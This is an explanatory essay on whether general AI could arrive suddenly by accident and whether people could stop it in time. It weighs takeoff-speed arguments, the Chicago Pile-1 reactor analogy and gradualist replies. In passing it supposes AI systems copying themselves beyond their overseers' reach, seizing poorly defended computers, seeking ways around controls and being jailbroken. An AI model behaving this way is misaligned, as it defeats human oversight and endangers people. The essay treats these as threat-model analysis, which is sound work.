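# Could general AI emerge suddenly by accident, and could it be shut down in time?

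## What the argument is about

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how it would arrive. Some think ordinary research could cross an unseen threshold and produce a system far more capable than anyone expected, too fast for people to respond. Others expect weaker, faulty systems to come first, and argue that their failures would give people warning and a chance to step in. Both sides worry about loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system.

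The two camps formed in public arguments over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for it in 2008, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who revived and extended his case in a 2018 essay. Their best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

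The question has since become a practical one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines general AI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is similar to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter. In early 2026, some heads of leading laboratories expected it within one to four years. Academics expected it later, but their forecasts were also getting earlier. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That date deserves little weight, since changing the wording of the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The trend towards earlier dates is better supported, because forecasts from prediction markets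 and from models based on computing power also moved earlier.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the case for a sudden and unstoppable arrival has four steps, each of which critics dispute.

1. Ordinary research continues. Companies and governments keep improving AI because each advance pays. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this pressure irresistible: Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Critics answer that people have a choice about what they build. Progress may also stall without any ban, and Vinge himself allowed that hardware might level off if engineers failed to automate its design.

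2. Some piece of that research crosses a threshold that nobody has recognised. A threshold effect is one in which a small change in an underlying quantity, near a particular value, causes a large change in the outcome. Critics reply that technologies seldom behave this way. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, an advance well above the past trend, by the years of earlier progress that it delivers at once, and finds jumps of more than about ten years rare. The arguments for treating general AI as an exception struck its authors as uncompelling, though "not decisively so". Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, defends the sudden picture and still concedes that very profitable technologies rarely leap ahead through a breakthrough that people could have made years before.

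3. Ability then rises fast. The usual mechanism is a research feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. Sceptics doubt that the loop would keep its strength, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each later one costs more.

4. People cannot respond in time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that accelerated change would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than the one human institutions are designed for, with no room for slow trial and error. The counterargument is that much of the trial and error would already have happened on weaker systems. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of "jailbreaks", inputs that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now find such a weakness and patch it in the next version. In a slow takeoff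 they could carry on like that. In a fast one they might have to close every gap before release, because a later system could become too powerful to modify safely.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw the danger as coming from competition for scarce resources that people need to survive. An AI with other uses for those resources would be dangerous even if it were indifferent to people rather than hostile.

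The fourth step compares two lengths of time. The warning window runs from the first recognisable warning sign to the point after which nobody can stop the system. A warning sign is any observation that should raise the estimated chance of losing control. The response time is how long people need to notice the problem, understand it, decide to stop it and carry the decision out. People keep control if the response time is shorter than the warning window. Suppose engineers see a model copying its own files on a Monday, and by Thursday the copies will have spread to computers they cannot reach, so the warning window is three days. The team may be able to shut the model down within an hour, but if its managers first spend a week arguing over whether the copying was a bug, the shutdown will come too late.

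Whether there is enough time to respond therefore depends on more than the speed of progress. A slow rise in ability can leave little time if nobody recognises the early signs, and good preparation can make even a short time sufficient. The most persuasive sign would be a warning shot, meaning a harmful incident, short of catastrophe, that shows the danger is real. Less obvious signs include a jump in a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Sarma and colleagues want monitors to track such measures continuously and to build systems that detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

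### Three meanings of "by accident"

People who speak of general AI emerging by accident may have any of three quite different events in mind.

The plainest meaning of "by accident" is that nobody was trying to build general AI. A team might set out to make a better translation program, for example, and find that it has made a general mind. This is now hard to believe of the leading laboratories, which openly seek general AI. It could still happen in a small group working on an unfamiliar design, but even then, anyone who found a much more powerful kind of AI would probably have been looking for something like it.

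General AI could also be accidental in its timing or capability. Developers might be trying to build it but succeed years earlier than they expected, or train a system far more capable than the one they had planned for. This kind of accident remains plausible because developers can intend to build general AI without knowing which attempt will succeed, and the changes in expert forecasts show how unsettled expectations are. A laboratory surprised in this way might still have an unfinished safety plan that it had meant to complete before a later model.

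Finally, a dangerous ability may come as a by-product of general training. Developers train a modern model on broad material, rather than programming each ability, and test it afterwards to find out what it can do. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody predicted it from the smaller ones. A company may want a model that is good at repairing software and get one that is also good at breaking into it. This kind of accident is the easiest of the three to believe, because it requires neither general AI nor a jump in overall ability. It also proves less, because a model with an unplanned skill at breaking into computers is still some way short of a system that nobody can stop.

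So even a laboratory that is trying to build general AI could build it by accident, in the sense that its staff may not have intended its timing, its strength or all of its abilities.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

A second ambiguity has confused the debate more than the first. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two hypotheses that earlier writers often conflated. One is sudden emergence, which Issawiki, an online reference work, describes in its entry *Sudden emergence* as a series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a sudden jump to an extremely capable one. The other is explosive aftermath, in which AI improves extremely fast once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes the first as a discontinuity to general AI and the second as a discontinuity from it.

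Writers use "fast takeoff" and "hard takeoff" for either of the two, and a reader often cannot tell which one they mean. But either could happen without the other, and the four combinations leave people in very different positions.

| | Explosive aftermath | No explosive aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden emergence** | Little to learn from beforehand, and little time afterwards | Little to learn from beforehand, but time to study the first general system |
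| **Gradual emergence** | Years of weaker systems to learn from, then a very fast final stretch | Time to learn both before and after |

The distinction matters because evidence for one hypothesis is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Proof that a general AI could redesign itself within a week would strongly support an explosive aftermath. It would not show whether the world had first spent ten years living with slightly less capable systems, finding their faults and learning to contain them. A long record of smooth progress up to general AI counts against sudden emergence but gives much less assurance about what follows. Gradual emergence with an explosive aftermath is the hardest combination to judge, because there would certainly be warnings, but they would come from systems unlike the ones people eventually had to control.

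Smooth progress can also be fast. CeSIA treats speed and continuity as separate properties of a takeoff. A discontinuity is a departure from the trend, so when the trend is already steep, a year without one can still bring enormous change. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, and in his view AI would already be transforming the economy before the most powerful systems appeared. Gradualists who rely on having time to react therefore need progress to be slow as well as smooth.

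### Turing, Good and Vinge

The ideas of a threshold, an intelligence explosion and a surprise first appeared in three separate texts, spread over more than forty years. Later accounts often merge them, so the original wording is worth checking.

The threshold comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing answered an old objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile "of less than critical size" causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the whole pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "super-critical",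 and a single idea may lead them to an entire theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine.

Physicists use the term multiplication factor for the average number of new events, *m*, that each event causes in a chain reaction. The threshold is at *m* = 1. If each idea leads on average to *m* others and *m* is below one, a single idea yields 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) ideas in all. That total is ten when *m* is 0.9 and a hundred when *m* is 0.99. Above one, the sum has no limit, and the growth continues until something outside the process stops it. An observer who counted only the ideas could see the total rise without learning how close *m* was to one.

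But Turing was writing about originality. The passage doesn't mention a machine improving itself or escaping control, and he said it was not an argument but one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". His remarks on surprise bear more directly on accidents. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing wrote, and he blamed hasty calculation. He thought it a fallacy to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A developer who has to test a trained model to discover its abilities is in a position close to that teacher's. Turing did take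 up the question of control a year later. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The idea of an explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, Good (1959) reasoned that a machine that is "good enough" could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good (1965) gave the famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence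 explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People would then never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

Good's intelligence explosion begins only after an ultraintelligent machine exists, and he did not expect that machine to arrive by accident. He imagined a deliberate and very expensive project built around an artificial neural network. He thought its design would not begin until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small", and that until then the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership. One of his remarks does suggest a sudden jump. If anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. On that estimate, doubling the budget would probably be enough to go from an unremarkable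 machine to an uncontrollable one. He gave no calculation to support the estimate.

Vinge added the idea that the builders themselves could be surprised, in a paper for a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The paper was about the "Singularity", his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and existing ways of predicting the future fail. "The precipitating event will likely be unexpected," he wrote, "perhaps even by the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". What came next might take a month or two, or a day or two. In this scenario, the AI emerges suddenly with an explosive aftermath, and it is an accident in that its builders did not expect its timing or strength. Vinge offered this as conjecture and did not explain how a small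 adjustment would have so large an effect.

In the same paper, Vinge also expected "symptoms" in the years beforehand: automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, unemployment caused by technology would finally become real, and radical ideas would spread faster. He saw no contradiction between these symptoms and a final surprise, and there need not be one. The symptoms can build up for years without revealing which experiment will produce the AI, and researchers would need to know that to stop it in time.

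## The case for a sudden jump

Vinge imagined researchers producing a superhuman mind by tweaking a few parameters, but he did not explain how such a small change could have that effect. Yudkowsky (2008) offered an explanation in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a self-improving AI might have a critical point, as a nuclear reactor does, and that researchers working at an ordinary pace could push it past that point without any dramatic step. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, and was still using that example in 2025. His critics mostly accept the physics but dispute whether AI resembles a reactor.

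### Chicago Pile-1

In the autumn of 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked some 45,000 graphite blocks in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field, with about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide spaced among them. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept *k* below one while the crew worked.

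On 2 December, Fermi had a colleague pull the last cadmium rod out in steps. After each step the radiation climbed and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, because *k* had reached 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes before Fermi shut the pile down, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Those 14 doublings multiplied the radiation by about 16,000.

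Yudkowsky was struck by how little had changed. The team had added material slowly, layer by layer, with no large addition at the end. Yet a reaction dies away if each fission causes an average of 0.9994 more, and grows until something stops it if the average is 1.0006. Similarly, if each improvement an AI made to itself led to an average of 0.9994 more, the AI would eventually run out of improvements and need its makers to supply the next one. At an average of 1.0006, it could keep improving without their help.

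About 0.65% above the critical point, a pile reaches a second threshold, beyond which its reaction runs away faster than any operator can respond. Fermi's working range, between a pile that did little and one that would destroy itself, was less than one percent wide.

### Delayed neutrons and the time to act

Operators can control a pile within that range because some neutrons arrive late. Nearly all neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are released at the moment the nucleus splits. The rest, the delayed neutrons, come from fragments that decay afterwards. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a US Department of Energy training text, gives a delayed fraction of about 0.0065 and an average delay of 12.5 seconds for uranium-235. At *k* = 1.0006, prompt neutrons alone cause only 0.9935 × 1.0006 = 0.994 further fissions per fission. Because that is less than one, the reaction cannot grow until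 the delayed neutrons arrive. Prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves once *k* exceeds one by more than the delayed fraction, which is the source of the 0.65% figure.

The number of neutrons doubles roughly every 0.69*τ*/(*k* − 1) seconds, where *τ* is the average time in seconds between one fission and the next that it causes. Delayed neutrons bring this average to about 0.0065 × 12.5, or 0.08 seconds. The formula gives a doubling time of about a minute and a half, reasonably close to the two minutes of the actual run. For prompt neutrons, *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006) gives an average of about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron had been prompt, the same pile at *k* = 1.0006 would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, and the 16,000-fold rise would have taken 16 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

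On the first day, the team stopped at about half a watt. Ten days later they ran the pile at 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation danger to people in and around the building, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. If an operator had left the rod out at half a watt, the power would have taken about 8.6 doublings to reach 200 watts, giving the crew 17 minutes to notice, agree that something was wrong and push a rod back in. With prompt neutrons only, they would have had ten seconds. Any one of the cadmium strips could take the pile below the critical point in either case, but with prompt neutrons only, a crew that needed a full minute to decide would have acted too late.

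Physicists at Los Alamos later set off a prompt reaction on purpose. Frisch (1945), in *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, describes how his group dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly, creating the conditions for a runaway for about a hundredth of a second. In that time the neutrons multiplied by a factor of up to a trillion. This was too fast for anyone to react, so the group had designed the experiment to end when the slug fell out of the other side. They could not hold the assembly in its dangerous state to measure it, because it would have blown up. Instead they measured safer arrangements and extrapolated, using a hypothesis about how the different effects would add up that they had been able to check only roughly.

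### What Fermi knew

The Chicago pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system, according to the American Physical Society. As one of its emergency measures, Norman Hilberry stood ready with an ax to cut a rope and drop a control rod. In Argonne National Laboratory's account, he later recalled feeling "silly as hell" because everyone trusted the science.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the trust was justified, and they build their main lesson on it. Fermi knew beforehand that the process was exponential, that it had a critical point, that delayed neutrons left a narrow safe band above that point, and roughly where the band ended. So he went to 1.0006 and stopped. A crew without the theory, stacking bricks to see whether a bigger heap would give more heat, would have watched the heat level off in one heap after another and then built a heap in which it kept rising. Inspectors and rulebooks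 would not have helped them much, since nobody would have known what rules to write.

On this view, AI developers resemble the crew without the theory. In a 2006 draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky described how researchers might create AI by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system worked. They could not tell which addition would be the critical one, and they could learn nothing about the next addition from a run of harmless ones.

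Fermi's team reached the critical size at only three quarters of the height that their most cautious estimates required. Smyth concludes that the earlier experiments had led them to underestimate the multiplication factor. But they avoided going critical by mistake because they took measurements as the pile grew. Near the threshold, the neutron activity at the centre rises towards infinity, which makes it hard to extrapolate, so they plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. This fell in a straight line that reached zero at the critical layer. The same method works for Turing's chain of ideas, because one divided by the total number of ideas is 1 − *m*, which falls in a straight line as *m* rises and reaches zero when *m* reaches one.

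People can therefore see a threshold coming if they know what to plot. This supports the gradualists, but it also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because people needed a theory of neutrons to identify the right quantity. AI developers have plenty of curves but no comparable theory for predicting where on any of them a self-sustaining process would begin.

Speed can also substitute for theory. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI points out in a comment that a fast controller can get by with poor predictions. Fusion machines, for example, contain plasma that would disperse within milliseconds, using control systems that are fast rather than sophisticated. Fermi's pile also had an automatic rod, which dropped on the morning of 2 December and shut the pile down while it was still short of critical. It is less clear whether anyone could build an equivalent for AI, which, unlike uranium,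 might look for ways around its controls.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that understanding can fail as well. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, was inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected. If a similar unknown effect had appeared in Chicago as the radiation rose, Fermi might have lost control of the pile.

### Chimpanzees and people

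Nuclear physics shows that thresholds exist in nature, but not that intelligence has one. To argue that it does, proponents of a sudden jump point to humans, the only known case of general intelligence.

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Ours are three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex, but nobody has found a special module for engineering that would explain why only humans have been to the Moon. The differences also built up gradually. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a steady increase in much the same material produced an enormous difference in results, and that this could happen again with AI. AI models also grow far faster than brains did. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that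 training sets. An unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That is about a thousandfold increase, equal to multiplying by the size ratio between human and chimpanzee brains five or six times.

Yudkowsky used to be more cautious about this evidence. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he called it "only a light suggestion" of a threshold. The two lineages have been apart long enough to accumulate many complex adaptations, so the gap may have come from a long cascade of changes instead of one final change. Or the decisive change may have been in motivation, if more curious individuals used similar brainpower differently. In that case he would not expect AI to show the same jump, although it might become useful at an earlier stage than evolution would suggest.

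AI Impacts raises a more basic objection. Evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans outdid earlier hominids by an unusual margin on that measure. Science and engineering were side effects, and a process may well produce such abilities late and abruptly when it isn't aiming at them. AI developers are aiming at them, so they would probably get inferior versions first, just as a breeder who selected for humanlike thinking might get a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains the gap between humans and apes. Language allowed people to pass on what they learned, so much of our advantage may come from shared knowledge.

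The point about groups is strong because it changes what the threshold was. If it was language, today's models are already past it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the outset, and that these may not act as thresholds for it. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* treats humans as a spectacular exception to the rule that each gain in animal capability took an exponential increase in brain size. The title implies that such an exception will not happen again. The comparison with chimpanzees does show that brain size can be a poor guide to what an animal will achieve, but it is only one example and gives no reason to think that a second gap of the same kind lies ahead.

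A related argument is that steady progress in AI would look sudden to people even if there were no threshold. We tend to picture intelligence on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, but on a scale from amoeba to human that whole range is a dot. An AI could therefore improve steadily for years, look stupid throughout, and then cross the human range in a month. Yudkowsky did not find this exact scenario plausible, because he did not expect a self-improving AI to progress steadily. AI Impacts replies that people differ from one another much more than this picture implies, and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, so there would be no single month in which AI passed us.

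### The missing piece

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the best-known formula for a sudden jump in his book *Superintelligence*. In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his three scenarios. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

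The formula's prediction depends on how effort and recalcitrance change. Bostrom expected effort to grow during a takeoff unless people deliberately prevented it. A promising system would attract more money and researchers, and later it would do much of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance could be extremely low. If programmers lacked only one insight, then on the day they found it, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" (*Superintelligence*, 2014).

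Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the missing insight might concern long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, which AI may lack in a way that humans never did. If an engineer knew every textbook but forgot each day's work overnight, giving him an ordinary memory would not make him any cleverer, but he could suddenly take on projects that last a year. The jump would be large because all his other abilities were already in place. They think there could be a dozen candidates for the missing insight and do not claim to know which is right.

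AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple and valuable things but large jumps have been rare, so simplicity cannot often be enough to cause one. It also argues that if guns fire at 100 metres per second, and one that reached 500 would be a hundred times more useful, manufacturers will spend heavily to build it, up to almost a hundred times what they spend now. The new gun will be much faster, but it will also be much more expensive, so buyers will get only modestly more for their money. By the same reasoning, if everyone can see that memory is what AI lacks, laboratories will pay for clumsy partial solutions long before anyone finds a good one.

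In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson used the career of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, to argue against a sudden jump from a single insight. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because a tool also needs thousands of small insights, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback was weaker in Engelbart's case than it would be for an AI improving itself, because the tools helped his engineers without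 improving their brains.

Despite these replies, the missing-piece argument still holds for pieces that nobody suspects are missing. Gun makers invest in a faster gun because they know what it would be worth, but nobody invests in closing a gap they haven't noticed. An unsuspected piece could therefore be easy to find and still make a great difference. Memory, the usual example, is a rather weak one, since laboratories can work on any gap that outsiders can name. Hanson's thousands of small insights would still matter after an unsuspected discovery, because first versions are usually crude.

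### Unused computing power

Even a modest discovery might have a large effect if there were a lot of idle hardware to run it on. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang. *Hard Takeoff* describes an overhang in speed. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to turn that speed into thought, so whoever found the right method would get all of it at once.

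A sudden jump could also come from the AI acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined a system running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cluster. He pointed out that hominid brains took about five million years to become five times larger, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He allowed that the returns might be poor, with 10,000 times the computing power making the AI improve itself only ten times faster.

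Those figures are less alarming than they look. A tenfold speedup shortens fifty years to five, which in Bostrom's terms is a moderate takeoff. A takeoff in minutes or days would require each improvement to speed up the next considerably, and the extra hardware does not guarantee that.

AI Impacts thinks the argument is confused. Almost all software costs a lot to write and next to nothing to copy, yet new programs don't usually transform the world suddenly, because each one replaces something slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but those machines already had audio players. Training an AI also takes much more computing than running it, so anyone who can train one can immediately run many copies, but developers could do that with the previous model too. And if extra hardware brought such large gains, they would already have bought it.

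A contributor to *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff weak for a similar reason. Bostrom relied partly on idle hardware and partly on a "content overhang", the human writing that an AI could absorb once it could read. Each can speed up progress only once, and the contributor thought both had probably been used up.

The hardware argument is weaker now than it was in 2008. Nearly all the world's computers were then doing something other than AI, so they would have been available to run a system that suddenly succeeded. Laboratories now run their models on the largest clusters they can get. AI Impacts grants that easy copying could amplify a jump that had some other cause. If a new method cut the computing needed for each copy to a tenth, its owner could immediately run ten times as many copies. So spare hardware does little to make a jump more likely, but it would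 leave people less time to respond to one.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

With the supporting arguments weakened, the case depends more on the comparison with the pile. One difficulty is that a pile has two variables, *k* and the number of neutrons, while the simplest models of self-improvement have only one. The arrangement of fuel and cadmium sets *k*, and adding neutrons does not change it, so Fermi could fix *k* with a rod and watch the result. In the simple models, intelligence both grows and drives its own growth.

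*Hard Takeoff* illustrates such a loop with the equation for compound interest, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Any positive *m* gives exponential growth, and a smaller *m* only makes it slower, so the equation has no critical point above zero. One commenter under the post therefore objected that nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could admit that no mathematics would predict the course of a takeoff and still be confident that it would not unfold at a comfortable human pace. He replied that an astronomer who cannot predict where an asteroid will go can still judge that it will probably miss a small keyhole in space. He thought the range of speeds at which people could keep up was similarly narrow, with all other speeds either much slower or much faster. The reply is coherent, but it assumes that the range of manageable speeds is small compared with the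 range of likely ones. A commenter pointed out that AI begins on a human timescale, because humans do all the early work.

Fire might be a better comparison, because it both needs and produces heat, and it still has an ignition point. But that point exists because a small flame loses heat faster than it produces it. It is hard to see what the corresponding loss would be in research, since an AI that fails to find an improvement keeps the ones it has.

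In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky supplies the missing variable by treating computing power as the equivalent of uranium. More computing power raises the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, and at some level that average may pass one. This gives the analogy a threshold, but AI still differs from the pile because its growth changes the multiplication factor. A better AI may be a better researcher, which raises the factor, or it may have used up the easy discoveries, which lowers it. Neither effect arose in Fermi's half-watt run. Which effect would be stronger depends on the returns to AI research.

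The speed in the analogy also depends on how short the neutron generations are. At a factor of 1.0006, a chain reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. At a thousandth of a second per generation, that takes the 1.2 seconds calculated above. If an AI took a day to find, build and test each improvement, the same number of generations would take more than three years. To double in a week at that pace, the factor would have to be about 1.1. For a sudden takeoff, an AI just past the threshold would therefore also need a very short cycle of improvement or a factor that keeps rising. Yudkowsky expected short cycles, since transistors are so much faster than neurons, and he warned against confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a real AI. But an AI that has to train new models and wait for the results cannot do everything at the speed of its transistors.

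A reaction just short of critical would also be hard to overlook. At a factor of 0.9, each improvement people made would lead to nine more, and at 0.99 it would lead to ninety-nine. The amount of warning would depend on how quickly the factor was rising. Fermi's pile went from very nearly critical to critical in a single afternoon.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against a different conclusion that people sometimes draw from nuclear history, that AI will advance in a sudden leap because nuclear weapons did. Yudkowsky's analogy instead concerns how one pile behaves as its builders add fuel. The atomic bomb was one of the most abrupt advances on record. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. The leap happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones,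 with nothing in between, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to that gap. She also considered whether the need for a critical mass might have caused the leap by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons, but it could account for only a tiny part. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb, so even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

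Yudkowsky and Soares still think AI will probably cross critical thresholds, but their wider case does not depend on a sudden jump, because they believe superintelligent AI would be fatal to humanity whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They see the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early, since people who wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task may have very little time left.

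## The case that warnings would come first and people could intervene

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act early because AI might cross a threshold without warning. Gradualists expect plenty of warning. They argue, mainly from how people make things, that weaker AI would arrive before dangerous AI and that people would learn enough from the weaker AI to control the dangerous kind. They have much better evidence for the first claim.

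### Worse versions come first

According to Astral Codex Ten, the common-sense core of Christiano's argument is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly less remarkable one last year. The slightly worse machine would still be impressive, so a transformative technology should seldom appear without earlier versions that matter. The argument needs both claims, because an earlier version can be easier to build and still be useless, like a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river. Christiano thinks a system somewhat short of general AI would instead have almost as much effect on the world as general AI itself.

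Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate.

A world that AI had already changed that much would also be harder to take over. Christiano thought in 2018 that if a system slightly worse than general AI appeared that year, it would almost certainly give its owner a decisive advantage. But he expected that by the time anyone could build such a system, rivals would have systems nearly as good.

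He answers several arguments for a jump by saying that a weaker version would have come first. If general AI could improve itself, a worse AI would already have been improving itself more slowly. If enlarging a trained model could produce a leap, somebody would already have trained a smaller one and gained part of the benefit. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the historical pattern, but he has not found an argument for a jump in AI nearly as strong as the physical reasons for the nuclear one.

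Katja Grace of AI Impacts reached much the same view at the same time. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she collected reasons to expect a jump and found none of them very compelling. But many people who had thought about the question still gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability, so she concluded that she was probably missing something.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he thinks AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning, because most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one. He adds that citation counts show no field of academic research advancing mainly in large leaps.

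In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson considers a story in which one AI improves enormously inside a single project while its goals change. He puts the probability well below 1%. The advance would have to be unusually large, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret within one project for a long time, and he thinks each of these is rare. He also thinks owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would probably notice such a change.

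At least one of those rarities is now common, since a single AI model can write software, operate a computer and carry out research. Hanson's low figure also applies only to a secret leap by one project, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a loss of control that develops across many companies in plain view. When he made his argument about warnings, he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. If the laboratory heads who expect it within a few years are right, most of the small improvements have already happened, and the warnings should be visible now.

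### What people will pay for

Steady improvement can have an abrupt effect. Boats might get a little better every year until, one year, a boat can reach the next island. AI might likewise improve smoothly, then suddenly become able to run a company or overpower a government.

AI Impacts answers with the reasoning behind its gun example, that people who foresee a large payoff will spend most of its value on getting there. Investors who can see that general AI would be hugely valuable should therefore pay for expensive, inferior versions long before a good one is possible. The argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts is unsure how well history supports it. The atomic bomb, for example, seems to fit, because it was a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in value for money.

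The atomic bomb is an awkward example for anyone worried about safety, because its cost did not protect the people of Hiroshima. Similarly, a bullet that travels five times as fast carries 25 times the energy, whatever the gun cost. Payoff smoothing makes investors' returns more gradual, but technical ability can still jump, and people's chances of keeping control depend on that ability.

The argument also applies only to payoffs that somebody foresees. A company that pays for skill at repairing software may also get skill at breaking into it, with no separate investment to make the second skill arrive gradually. Gradualists can still expect a visible sign that something is coming, because very large spending is hard to hide. But it can be hidden, as when the US government kept the atomic bomb project secret from the public until it used the bomb.

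### Small failures before large ones

Weaker systems help only if people learn from them. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, points out that the standard disaster story leaves no opportunity to learn, because it begins with a massive jump by a single system. In the story, a factory owner receives a superintelligent AI and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Nobody has previously dealt with a less capable machine that misunderstood its instructions.

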